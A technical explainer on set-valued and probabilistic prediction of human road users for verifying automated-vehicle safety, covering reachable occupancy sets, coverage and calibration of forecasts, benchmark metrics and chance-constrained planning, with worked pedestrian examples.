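# Set-valued and probabilistic prediction of human road users for verifying the safety of automated driving

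## What does an automated vehicle need to know about the people around it?

An automated vehicle uses software to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. It shares the road with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and must plan its motion a few seconds ahead, before it can see what they do. Motion prediction estimates where they will be during those seconds. Most predictors produce likely trajectories or probabilities, but a set-valued predictor produces a region of ground meant to contain a person whatever that person does within stated limits. Engineers use these regions to verify a plan. If the planned motion stays clear of every region, the vehicle will not hit anyone as long as people stay inside their regions.

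### From sensors to a plan

Researchers call the automated vehicle whose motion is being planned the ego vehicle. Its software usually runs in stages, and Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, describes a typical sequence. The software first locates the car using a detailed map and live sensor data. Perception software then detects pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). A predictor estimates the "many possible paths" that each of them may take. Finally, the planner chooses the ego vehicle's trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to every point.

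The links are not always this separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one learned component both predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Some competitors go further and rely on a single "end-to-end" model, a trend that a Waymo vice president criticises in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such a model may produce no separate forecast to inspect, but the safety of its driving still depends on what other people do next.

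The vehicle repeats this chain continually. The predictor in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) is fast enough for 50 new plans a second. Each prediction covers the next few seconds, called the prediction horizon. In the paper's road tests, the horizon was 3 s, during which a car at 10 m/s covers 30 m. Constant replanning corrects many errors, because a new prediction replaces a bad one almost at once, but it cannot correct all of them. A car braking from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² needs 2.5 s and 12.5 m to stop, so an error discovered too late may leave the car too little room to stop.

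Sensors can measure a person's position and speed, with errors that engineers can bound, but they cannot measure a decision the person has yet to make. Li, Balaci and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization*, note that observed motion alone may not determine intent. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a vehicle nearing a junction in a lane marked for both straight on and left, which can do either after exactly the same approach. Pedestrians are harder to predict because the road layout constrains them less, and their goals and their ties to the people they walk with are often not visible. Traffic rules narrow the options, but people speed, cross solid lines and run red lights.

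### One pedestrian at the kerb, four kinds of prediction

Suppose a pedestrian is 2 m from the kerb and walking straight towards it at 1.5 m/s. The ego vehicle is approaching at 10 m/s, with its front 20 m from the line on which the pedestrian would cross, so it will get there in 2 s. Its near side will pass 1 m out from the kerb. The pedestrian may stop or walk on. *Will the Pedestrian Cross?* compared four prediction methods on this kind of scene, using stereo cameras in a vehicle. All four performed about equally well when people kept walking, but their performance differed when people stopped, which is when accurate prediction matters most for planning.

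In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici sort predictors by whether they output a single future, a finite list of futures, a probability distribution, or a bounded set containing infinitely many futures.

Suppose the predictor outputs a single trajectory, in which a pedestrian stops at the kerb. If the car plans to drive on at 10 m/s, the plan involves no collision. If the predictor had instead assumed that the pedestrian would keep walking at their current speed, it would have placed them 1 m into the road after 2 s, level with the side of the car, and the same plan would have led to a crash. As Pek, Koschi and Althoff explain in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, a plan checked against a single trajectory is safe only if the other person does not deviate from the predicted motion.

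The predictor might output a finite list of trajectories, such as stopping at the kerb, walking on, and turning along the pavement. Li and colleagues pose the problem this way, with each trajectory representing one plausible behaviour. The planner can then slow down to avoid all three. But the pedestrian might also break into a jog, or step into the road and freeze. No finite list covers every possibility, so avoiding every listed trajectory does not prove that the vehicle will avoid the unlisted ones.

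*A probability distribution* might assign 70% to the pedestrian stopping and 30% to walking on, each with some spread in position. The planner can then compute a collision probability for every candidate plan, here roughly 0.3 for driving on, and weigh it against the delay that braking would cause. Neither of the simpler outputs allows this without added probabilities. However, the calculation does not prove that a plan is safe. Many distributions give every region some probability and so exclude none, and Althoff and Magdici warn that even a computed collision probability of zero does not generally imply that no collision is possible. Whether 30% was the right number is a separate question, and the answer depends on how one scores forecasts.

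To predict a bounded set, the predictor starts from limits on the pedestrian's motion. Koschi and Althoff's default limits are an acceleration of at most 1.0 m/s² in any direction, a speed of at most 2.0 m/s, and a body that fits in a disc of radius 0.25 m. Under those limits, and ignoring any traffic rule, the pedestrian's centre can have moved between 1.0 m and about 3.9 m forward after 2 s, and up to 2 m to either side. Adding the body gives the occupancy set, which is all the points on the ground that the pedestrian may cover at that time. The set first touches the car's path after about 1.4 s and extends 1.1 m into it when the car arrives, so driving on fails the check. Braking at 4 m/s² passes, because the car stops 7.5 m short of the crossing line while the set reaches less than 3.5 m along the road. If the car had started only 5 m from the line, driving on would also have passed,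 because a car 4.5 m long would have cleared the line in under a second, before the set reached its path.

The set doesn't indicate how likely each state is. Someone looking at a phone and someone waiting for a friend on the pavement get the same set if they have the same position and speed. Some systems therefore combine sets with predictions of likely motion. *SanDRA* (2025), a decision-making system built around a large language model, uses the most likely trajectories of other vehicles to capture interaction and uses sets to mark the states that the ego vehicle must not enter. Althoff and Magdici instead use informal predictions to guide a long plan and sets to verify only the next short piece of it, because sets grow with the prediction horizon and would soon block the road.

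### Coverage, and why size belongs next to it

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true future trajectory lies inside the predicted set, but reported coverage figures can refer to rather different events.

The weakest form of coverage requires only that the pedestrian be inside the predicted set at one instant, such as 2 s ahead. A planner needs the pedestrian to be inside the set at every moment up to the horizon. Suppose a set covers 99% of cases at each of 20 time steps. Coverage of the whole trajectory is also 99% if the misses all fall in the same cases, but drops to 80% if they fall in different ones. The strictest form requires the sets to contain all nearby road users at once. With ten people around the car and 99% coverage of each whole trajectory, joint coverage can be as low as 90%. It also matters whether the set must contain a person's entire body or only its centre.

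*FloCOS* (Dong, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which learns occupancy sets for vehicles from recorded traffic, uses a fairly strict criterion that requires the vehicle's full footprint to lie inside the set at all 20 steps over 2 s. It meets this criterion in 99.3% of 1,000 test scenes. Each scene contributes only one target vehicle, so the figure does not measure how often the sets would contain every vehicle at a busy junction.

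Researchers also choose a target coverage in advance. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) require a region that contains the unknown outcome with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable failure rate. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to size the region.

On its own, high coverage is cheap. A set that contains the entire street, pavements included, covers every pedestrian on it, and no car could ever move. A milder form of the trouble serves as the motivating example in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023): one person on a zebra crossing, with a set so large that it holds up two approaching automated vehicles. So a coverage figure needs a set size beside it. Dong and colleagues divide the area of the set by the area of the vehicle's true footprint. (For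 pedestrians that ratio runs much higher, as the body is so small. The set in the kerb example covers about 12 m² after 2 s, some sixty times the disc that stands for the person.)

They then gave the same planner several kinds of set, inserted a simulated ego vehicle into the recorded scenes, and counted how often the vehicle got through without a collision, a road violation or a failure to find a plan.

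| Sets given to the planner | Coverage over 2 s | Area ratio | Manoeuvres completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned unions of polygons (FloCOS) | 99.3% | 3.10 | 85.6% |
| Learned ellipses | 98.8% | 3.98 | 59.1% |
| Regions derived from a trajectory distribution | 69.7% | 2.18 | 85.2% |
| Traffic-rule sets, adapted from Koschi and Althoff | 83.3% | 8.59 | 3.1% |

The two learned methods have nearly the same coverage, but the car finishes far more often with the smaller sets. The traffic-rule sets were the largest and still missed one vehicle in six, so a larger set does not ensure coverage if the assumptions behind it are wrong for the scene. These sets came from an adaptation by Dong and colleagues, and a different setup might have done better. The regions from a trajectory distribution failed to contain the vehicle in 30% of scenes, yet the planner using them did practically as well as the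 planner using FloCOS. In at least 15% of all scenes, therefore, the region missed the vehicle and the car still completed its drive. A miss causes harm only when the plan leads through the part of the road that the set left out, so completed drives are poor evidence that the sets were right. The simulation was also lenient, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle did.

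### From coverage to safety

The step from sets to safety is short. Write O(t) for the union of the occupancy sets of all other road users at time t, and O_ego(t) for the ground that the ego vehicle may cover. The theorem that Pek and colleagues use states that the planned trajectory is free of collisions up to the horizon t_h if

O_ego(t) ∩ O(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to t_h.

Two bodies cannot collide if the sets containing them have no point in common, because colliding bodies share at least one point, and that point would have to lie in both sets.

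The safety argument rests on two premises. *Containment* means that the true motion of every relevant road user lies inside the sets. This includes people the sensors have not detected, so Koschi and Althoff add imaginary "phantom" road users at the edges of the visible area. *Avoidance* means that the ego vehicle stays outside the sets, both in its plan and on the road. Wind, sensor noise and imperfect steering push a car off its plan, so Pek and colleagues enlarge O_ego(t) to allow for such deviations. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves 2.5 m between checks spaced 0.25 s apart, and checking only isolated moments would miss this motion, so Althoff and Magdici compare the regions swept during whole intervals.

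A coverage rate gives a weaker guarantee than certain containment. If all the people around the vehicle stay within their predicted sets in at least a share 1 − δ of cases, and the vehicle always avoids those sets, then at most a share δ of cases can end in a collision within the horizon. The actual share will usually be lower, because many departures from the predicted sets don't lead to a collision.

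### Checking each plan, or testing the planner

Online verification applies this inference during driving, to each new plan before the vehicle executes it. Koschi and Althoff did so with a BMW 5 series in a parking lot on 9 November 2018. The car received trajectories that followed a fixed path at 2 m/s and ignored pedestrians. The software added a braking manoeuvre to each trajectory that would stop the car within 1.6 s, and the car executed the combined trajectory only if it avoided the pedestrian's predicted occupancy. When a pedestrian blocked the path, no new trajectory passed this check, so the car followed the last verified one and stopped. A few seconds later the pedestrian walked away and a new trajectory passed.

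Testing before release instead measures how well the planner performs over a large number of situations. Pek and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving vehicle would need 440 million km of test driving to demonstrate with 95% confidence that it outperforms humans, and the count would start again after each major software change. A large fleet can now approach such distances. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the company's driverless total above 320 million km. Pek and colleagues also estimate that there are 10⁸² distinct traffic situations, based on twenty values for each of 63 variables. A great many of these combinations must be nearly identical, so the estimate is a stronger argument against listing every situation than against testing.

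The two approaches work together, and Lindemann and colleagues recommend using both. Waymo uses both. It tests its driving software in simulation and reviews it before deployment, and on the road a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. That layer is partly learned, so its checks differ from a geometric proof over bounded sets. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim to provide such a proof of legal safety, which means that the ego vehicle causes no collision as long as other people follow the formalized traffic rules.

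## What do probabilistic forecasts provide, and what do they leave out?

The 30% chance that the pedestrian at the kerb walks on usually comes from a learned forecaster, a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict how road users tend to move.

### How a learned forecaster works

*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes ModeSeq, a forecaster that won one track of Waymo's 2024 prediction challenge. A later version won the 2025 challenge for interacting road users. ModeSeq's input includes the position, speed, heading and size of every nearby driver, cyclist and pedestrian at each recent time step, and a map made of short line segments that carry lane and traffic-rule information.

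An encoder combines these inputs through attention, which updates each item in the scene with information from the items most relevant to it. The network relates each track to its own past, then to the map, then to the other tracks, and runs this cycle twice. The resulting description of a car reflects which lane it is in and whether a cyclist is slowing down ahead of it. A decoder turns the description into six future trajectories, or modes. It generates them in sequence, taking the earlier ones into account so that later ones do not repeat them. Each mode has a confidence score between 0 and 1.

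Many forecasters output a full probability distribution instead, typically a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions):

p(y) = Σ_k π_k · N(y; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here y is a future trajectory, μ_k is the k-th predicted trajectory, the covariance Σ_k describes the spread around it, and the weights π_k sum to 1. The Waymo forecaster in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also receives traffic-light states. At each step, it instead picks a small displacement from a fixed list, much as a language model picks its next word. Running it repeatedly produces many possible futures for eight road users together.

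All these networks learn from recordings that show one future per scene, although several were possible. Most developers therefore use winner-take-all training, which adjusts only the predicted trajectory closest to what happened. This keeps the predicted trajectories distinct, whereas adjusting all of them on every scene tends to make them converge.

### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks compare K predicted trajectories ŷ_k, usually six, with the true trajectory y over T time steps. Four measures are common:

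- Minimum average displacement error, minADE = min_k (1/T) Σ_t ‖ŷ_k(t) − y(t)‖, is the average distance between the true trajectory and the closest predicted one.
- Minimum final displacement error, minFDE = min_k ‖ŷ_k(T) − y(T)‖, is the smallest distance at the last time step.
- Miss rate is the share of cases in which every predicted trajectory ends too far from the true endpoint. The limit is 2 m on the public dataset Argoverse 2, as *HiMAP* (2026) explains, while Waymo's limit depends on the scenario.
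- Negative log-likelihood, NLL = −ln p(y), measures how little probability density the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better.

ModeSeq's results on Waymo's test set, averaged over several prediction horizons, differ a good deal by type of road user.

| Road user | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.68 m | 1.40 m | 11.3% |
| Pedestrians | 0.34 m | 0.71 m | 7.8% |
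| Cyclists | 0.69 m | 1.41 m | 17.1% |

For about one cyclist in six, none of the six predicted trajectories ends close enough to the cyclist's true final position. On Argoverse 2, a single ModeSeq network has a minADE of 0.63 m, a minFDE of 1.26 m and a miss rate of 14%.

The first three measures do not depend on the probabilities a forecaster assigns. Suppose that of 100 pedestrians who approach the kerb like the one in the example, 70 stay on the pavement and 30 cross. A forecaster outputs three trajectories that stay on the pavement and three that cross. For every pedestrian, the best of the six is 0.2 m from the true path on average (minADE) and 0.4 m from it at the end (minFDE), and the miss rate is zero. All three scores are better than ModeSeq's for pedestrians, and they would be the same if the forecaster gave the crossing trajectories a combined probability of 2% instead of the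 correct 30%.

NLL does change with the probabilities. Scored only on whether the pedestrian crosses, the forecast has an average NLL of −0.7 ln 0.98 − 0.3 ln 0.02 = 1.19, against 0.61 for the right probabilities. Even always forecasting 50% would do better, at 0.69. *DD-MDN* (2026) notes that NLL is a strictly proper score, meaning only the true distribution achieves the best expected value. Argoverse 2 also has a version of minFDE that adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the closest trajectory. The penalty can't exceed 1, so it is nearly the same for a probability of 2% as for one in a million.

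Real forecasters have a similar fault. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, tested Wayformer, a well-known forecaster that first generates 64 trajectories, more than most planners can use. When they kept the five most probable trajectories on the nuScenes driving dataset, the best of the five ended 8.3 m from the true endpoint on average. Merging neighbouring trajectories into five groups instead reduced this error to 3.1 m. They attribute the fault to winner-take-all training, which splits one common manoeuvre, such as a right turn, among many trajectories. Each trajectory then receives a small probability, so the whole manoeuvre can be missing from the top five.

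They then kept the 64 trajectories fixed and retrained only the probabilities. The NLL of the five-trajectory mixture fell from 4,404 to 1,796. Averages that large must be due in large part to scenes where the mixture put almost no probability near the true path. On Waymo's data the distance errors fell by less, and Wayformer's miss rate rose from 70% to 76%, so the correction is far from complete.

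Zhou and colleagues argue that planners need only the relative ranking of ModeSeq's confidence scores, so they don't require the scores to sum to 1. That is reasonable for a planner that follows the top-ranked trajectory, but a planner that limits the probability of a collision needs the probability of each trajectory.

### Planning with a limit on collision probability

Such a planner uses a chance constraint:

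P(collision with road user i at time t) ≤ ε

It then looks for the quickest or smoothest trajectory that satisfies the constraint. With ε = 5% and the forecaster that gives crossing a probability of 2%, the planner lets the car drive on at 10 m/s, although the real chance of a collision is 30%.

Errors in the spread can also make the computed collision probability wrong. If an automated car is passing a pedestrian whose sideways position is forecast as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, it must leave a gap of 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16 m, to keep the collision probability at 1% (ignoring the width of the body). If the true standard deviation is 1.0 m, the collision probability at that gap is 12%, but the planner still computes 1%.

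In two dimensions planners often use an approximation. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, estimate the collision probability as the forecast's density at the robot's position, multiplied by the area A of a disc whose radius is the robot's radius plus the pedestrian's. Solving for distance gives

d² ≥ −2 ln(2π √(det Σ) · ε / A), with d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

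where x is the robot's position and d, the Mahalanobis distance, counts standard deviations from the predicted mean μ. A larger covariance usually means a wider berth, but not always. If the forecast is spread thinly enough, its density is low everywhere, and the constraint permits the robot to drive straight through the predicted position.

The limit in this formula applies to one person at one time step, and the risks can add up over steps and people, just as coverage misses do. To limit the risk of the whole manoeuvre to 1%, a planner has to divide that 1% among all steps and people, which makes it more cautious.

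### When does a 95% region cover 95% of cases?

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it assigns probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. In a two-dimensional Gaussian forecast, the ellipse d ≤ r, where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean, contains a probability of 1 − e^(−r²/2), so the 95% ellipse has r = 2.45. This 95% comes from the Gaussian formula, not from observations of pedestrians. If real errors are also Gaussian but k times as large as the forecast implies, the same ellipse covers 1 − 0.05^(1/k²) of real positions, which is 95% for k = 1, 74% for k = 1.5 and 53% for k = 2.

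A forecast can be calibrated on average and still cover some behaviours poorly. If the ellipse covers 99% of people who keep walking and 59% of people who stop abruptly, and one person in ten stops abruptly, it still covers 95% of people overall.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues measured the discrepancy for several pedestrian forecasters. They used ETH and UCY, two public datasets of walking pedestrians, and trained on 70% of each scene's data. The forecasters received 3.2 s of motion and predicted the next 4.8 s. For Social-LSTM, a forecaster that accounts for neighbouring pedestrians, the table gives the share of true positions inside each of three ellipses, averaged over four scenes.

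| Ellipse | Calibrated Gaussian | Trained with NLL | Trained with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 39% | 54% | 48% |
| 2 standard deviations | 86% | 78% | 83% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99% | 89% | 94% |

With ordinary training, an outer ellipse meant to contain 99% of positions contained only 89%. In each of the four scenes, the outer ellipse held too few positions and the inner one too many. Most errors were smaller than the forecast implied, but a few were far larger. Inflating the covariance would enlarge both ellipses, which would improve the outer one but make the inner one worse, so the Gaussian shape is part of the problem.

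Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that the NLL objective causes this. One of its terms falls as the covariance shrinks and another falls as it grows, and training may fail to balance them. They also argue that NLL pushes d² towards zero, when it should follow a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 2. The second argument is weak by itself, because the first term counteracts this push and d² averages 2 at the optimum. A more ordinary cause may be that a network fits its covariance to its errors on training data, which tend to be smaller than its errors on new people. The new loss proposed by Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues directly compares the distribution of d² with the chi-squared distribution and roughly halves the shortfall in the outer ellipse.

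They then sent a simulated robot through the recorded crowds in 268 scenarios, comparing the old and new training for four forecasters in four scenes. With the new training, collision rates fell in ten of the 16 comparisons, rose in five and stayed the same in one. The largest drop was from 29% to 15%. In one scene, retraining a forecaster called DSTIGCN nearly tripled its average error, from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, yet the collision rate fell from 20% to 9% (about nine and four of 44 runs). The robot often took longer to reach its goal.

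The chance constraint probably contributed little to this improvement. With its limit of 20%, it never requires more than 0.54 m between centres for a round Gaussian, and the planner separately enforced 0.8 m from the predicted mean. Calibration must have helped mostly through another term in the planner, which penalises closeness to a pedestrian, measured in standard deviations.

Developers can also correct a forecaster after training. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) uses a separate 10% of the data to set a scaling factor for the covariance at each future time step. A factor above 1 means the forecaster was overconfident. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) model both the inherent randomness of driving and the uncertainty in the network itself. They note that modeling both does not guarantee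 the desired coverage, so they resize their regions with conformal prediction.

### Does a more accurate forecast make driving safer?

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) tested several forecasters with two planners in 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives. One planner used only the most probable trajectory of each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared separate plans for different predicted behaviours but kept the start of each plan identical, so that it could choose between them later. With learned forecasters, the single-trajectory planner collided in 10% to 16% of scenes and the contingency planner in 2% to 8%.

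Forecasting error mattered less. The forecaster MTR had a minFDE of 1.31 m, and a version with 86% fewer parameters had 1.40 m. The contingency planner collided in 2% of scenes with the smaller version and 8% with the larger one, but these are only one and four collisions, so the ranking could easily be chance. A firmer result is that the single-trajectory planner still collided in 12% of scenes when it received the true future of every road user, so better forecasting could not have prevented those collisions. Some may come from the simulation, where the other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not give way.

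*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) correlates forecast accuracy in each of 9,059 nuScenes scenes with a driving score that combines safety, comfort and efficiency, using one planner and three forecasters. The correlation was between −0.34 and −0.40, so scenes with more accurate forecasts tended to have worse driving scores. The correlation with collisions alone was close to zero. This doesn't show that better forecasters cause worse driving, because the comparison is between scenes. In slow, dense traffic, road users move only a little, so forecast errors are small even though driving is difficult, and that alone could produce a negative correlation.

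There is also good evidence that better forecasting helps. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on 447,000 hours of driving, and as the forecasting loss fell, driving in simulation improved. Their loss measures likelihood rather than minADE, the distance error of the best of six trajectories, and the same networks also plan the ego vehicle's motion. The networks they compared differ greatly in quality, whereas Bouzidi and colleagues note that 8 cm separates the top 20 entries on a Waymo leaderboard. Large improvements in a forecaster's probabilities may well improve driving even if reducing minADE by a few centimetres does not.

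Average error also gives little weight to rare, dangerous moments. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained simple classifiers to read predictions of other vehicles' positions from the internal activity of driving networks. In simulated near-collisions, the networks often predicted the critical vehicle's motion too late, despite good overall driving scores. When the researchers corrected a wrong internal prediction, the network's plan for the ego vehicle usually became safer. They read these plans from the network's activity too, so the result doesn't show whether the corrections would prevent collisions in a drive.

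### What probabilities add, and what they cannot bound

The best argument for probabilities is that a planner often has no option free of all conceivable risk. Suppose a car can pass close to a cyclist who might swerve or close to an oncoming car that might drift. If bounded sets cover both gaps, the check rejects both and gives no reason to prefer either, whereas a forecast that puts the collision risks at 1% and 0.01% shows which is safer. Probabilities also let a car keep moving past someone who is merely standing near the kerb. Wu and colleagues warn that without a meaningful ranking, a long list of improbable futures can cause abrupt, potentially unsafe braking in ordinary traffic.

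Forecasts can also represent how people's choices depend on each other. At a merge, one driver goes because another yields. Forecasting six trajectories for each of four drivers separately gives 1,296 combinations, many of which are impossible. The later version of ModeSeq predicts six futures for the interacting road users together. This is harder, and its miss rate is 38%. Other forecasters predict what people will do if the ego vehicle follows a particular plan. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) traces this approach to the earlier Multiple Futures Prediction. Sets computed from physical limits for each person separately do not represent these dependencies.

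Researchers who favour sets, such as Althoff and Magdici, object that a distribution does not strictly bound what a road user will do. Cutting the distribution off at 99.9% gives a region that can be treated as a set, but its edge depends on a learned covariance, and the pedestrian results above show how unreliable such an edge can be. Testing the edge also takes many cases. To be 95% confident that misses are rarer than one in 10,000, one needs about 30,000 independent cases without a miss. A pedestrian who turns back for a dropped phone may also match none of the trajectories that the network learned to predict.

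Sets depend on assumptions too, as shown by the cases that Dong and colleagues' traffic-rule sets missed. But an assumption such as a maximum acceleration of 1.0 m/s² is explicit, and anyone can check it against recorded motion. If it holds, the set provably contains the road user's motion. A forecast probability of 1% comes with no similar assumption to check, so it can be judged only by the forecaster's record over many cases.

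*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) combines set-valued and probabilistic prediction. Its forecast has several modes, each with a bounded region of drift and added Gaussian noise. In a nuScenes test with a static obstacle and a false-alarm rate of about 10%, the forecast led to 30% fewer collisions than a Gaussian mixture built on the same encoder when collisions were counted by whole trajectory, but the mixture did better when they were counted by single time step. Because the Gaussian noise is unbounded, the forecast gives no limited region that a person is certain to stay within.

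## How is the set of everything a road user could do computed?

A region that is certain to contain a person must be based on limits to how people can move, because recorded behaviour alone cannot rule out any movement. Reachability analysis computes such a region from these limits by finding every state that a system can reach. Das and Ornik note in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) that robotics researchers now use this method widely to check planned trajectories and to predict other traffic.

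### Initial states, a motion model and admissible inputs

The calculation needs the set S₀ of states that the road user may be in now. Sensors always measure position, speed and heading with some error, so S₀ contains every combination within that error. The calculation also needs a motion model, a differential equation ds/dt = f(s, u) that gives the rate of change of the state s under an input u. For a pedestrian, the input is an acceleration, and the set U contains every acceleration that the model allows, such as anything up to 1 m/s² in any direction. A set S can also limit the states, for instance to speeds of at most 2 m/s.

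Write χ(t; s₀, u) for the state at time t of a road user who starts at s₀ and applies the inputs u(τ) along the way. Koschi and Althoff define the reachable set as

R(t) = { χ(t; s₀, u) : s₀ ∈ S₀, and u(τ) ∈ U and χ(τ; s₀, u) ∈ S for every τ from 0 to t }.

A state belongs to R(t) if at least one admissible sequence of inputs leads to it. The inputs can change at any moment, so the set covers a person who speeds up, hesitates and turns back as well as one who keeps walking straight. Placing the road user's body at every state in R(t) gives the occupancy set.

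Kochdumper and Bak (2023) point out in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that R(t) cannot be computed exactly for most motion models. Engineers therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that encloses R(t). This preserves the guarantee, because an ego vehicle that stays out of the larger set also stays out of R(t). However, a plan that touches the larger set may still be safe, so a loose enclosure makes the vehicle reject some safe plans.

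Das and Ornik divide the general methods for computing reachable sets into two families. Hamilton–Jacobi methods can handle complicated dynamics, but the computation they need grows steeply with the number of state variables. Set-propagation methods move a simple shape forward in time, which takes less computation but can include many states the road user could not reach. Koschi and Althoff avoid most of this computation by replacing the real road user with several models so simple that a formula gives each reachable set.

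### A disc that grows with time

The simplest of these models is a point that can accelerate by up to a_max in any direction. If it starts at position s₀ with velocity v₀, its position at time t is

s(t) = s₀ + v₀t + ∫₀ᵗ (t − τ) u(τ) dτ.

The first two terms describe motion at constant velocity, and the integral is the deviation from it. Since no acceleration exceeds a_max, the deviation can't be longer than a_max ∫₀ᵗ (t − τ) dτ = ½ a_max t². Full acceleration in a constant direction reaches exactly that distance, and weaker accelerations reach everything closer. The reachable positions therefore fill a disc with

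centre c(t) = s₀ + v₀t and radius r(t) = ½ a_max t².

Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, with limits of 1 m/s² on acceleration and 2 m/s on speed. After 2 s, the centre of the disc is 2.8 m ahead of the start and the radius is 2 m, so the pedestrian is between 0.8 m and 4.8 m ahead. To end at the nearest point, the pedestrian would have to stop after 1.4 s and start walking back. To end at the farthest, they would have to reach 3.4 m/s, which exceeds the 2 m/s limit.

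A second model enforces that limit. It lets the pedestrian change velocity instantly but never move faster than 2 m/s. A person walking at 1.4 m/s needs at least 0.6 s to reach 2 m/s, so the algorithm keeps the first disc until then, when its radius is 0.18 m, and afterwards expands it at 2 m/s in every direction. After 2 s, this second disc has a radius of 2.98 m and is centred 0.84 m ahead of the starting point, so it reaches 3.82 m forward. It also extends 2.14 m behind the starting point, where the pedestrian could not be by then, but the first disc excludes that area. The two discs overlap from 0.8 m to 3.82 m ahead, and the overlap covers 9.4 m², a quarter less than the first disc alone.

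Even the overlap contains ground that the pedestrian cannot reach. Its two corners lie 3.07 m ahead and 1.98 m to either side. To get to either one within the acceleration limit, the pedestrian would have to accelerate fully in one direction for the whole 2 s and would end up moving at 2.6 m/s, which is above the speed limit. Both models include the corners because neither applies the other's limit.

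Measurement error enlarges the sets further. A position error of 0.2 m adds 0.2 m, while a speed error of 0.5 m/s adds 1 m to the first disc after 2 s. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, by Koschi, Pek and colleagues, used recordings made from a moving car, with error bounds of up to 0.96 m in position and 1.5 m/s in speed. Errors that large add almost 4 m to the forward reach after 2 s, twice as much as the acceleration limit does.

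The choice of a_max matters just as much. The same group has used 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0 m/s² for pedestrians in different experiments, which give radii of 1.2, 2.0 and 4.0 m after 2 s. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) instead estimates each vehicle's inputs from its observed motion to get a smaller set.

For a car, the disc soon becomes too large to be useful on its own. Koschi and Althoff's default acceleration limit for cars is 8 m/s², which gives a radius of 36 m after 3 s. If the car starts at 10 m/s, the disc then extends from 6 m behind its starting position to 66 m ahead and 36 m to each side, covering any buildings along the street.

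### From a disc to a stretch of road

The algorithm shrinks the disc using a map made of lanelets, short road segments with a left and a right edge. It joins lanelets into driving corridors, one for each route the driver could take, so a car approaching a fork gets a corridor for each branch. By default, a corridor includes neighbouring lanes in the same direction, so the prediction allows the car to change lanes freely but not to use the oncoming lane.

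Inside a corridor, the algorithm treats the car as a point moving along a line. It caps the speed at 1.2 times the legal limit. Above 7 m/s, it also reduces the maximum acceleration in inverse proportion to speed, because engine power is limited. With both restrictions, the car that starts at 10 m/s on a straight road with a 50 km/h limit can travel at most 45 m in 3 s, compared with 66 m without them. Since the algorithm excludes reversing, the rear end of the set is the point where the car would stop under full braking, 6.25 m ahead of the start.

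On a bend, the result depends on the line along which the algorithm measures distance. An earlier version used the centre of the lane, but Althoff and Magdici realised that this does not give an over-approximation, because drivers cut corners. In a right-angle bend with a lane 3.5 m wide, the inner edge is 2.7 m shorter than the centre line, so a driver who keeps to the inner edge could leave the predicted set. Finding the true shortest path would take too long, so their algorithm follows the inner edge and jumps instantly to the opposite edge where the road starts to bend the other way. No car can do this, but the resulting path is never longer than a real one. The algorithm then treats the full width of the corridor as reachable, up to the farthest point the car can reach.

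The shortest path is valid only for computing the front of the set. A driver who stays on the outside of the bend makes less progress along the inner edge than one who follows it, so a calculation along that edge could put the rear of the set too far forward. The algorithm therefore uses the disc to bound braking, because the disc does not depend on the shape of the road.

A car also cannot move sideways, so some ground beside it is out of reach. From the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and the largest steering angle δ, the algorithm computes how tightly the rear wheel on the inside of a turn can circle:

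r_turn = wheelbase / tan δ − width / 2.

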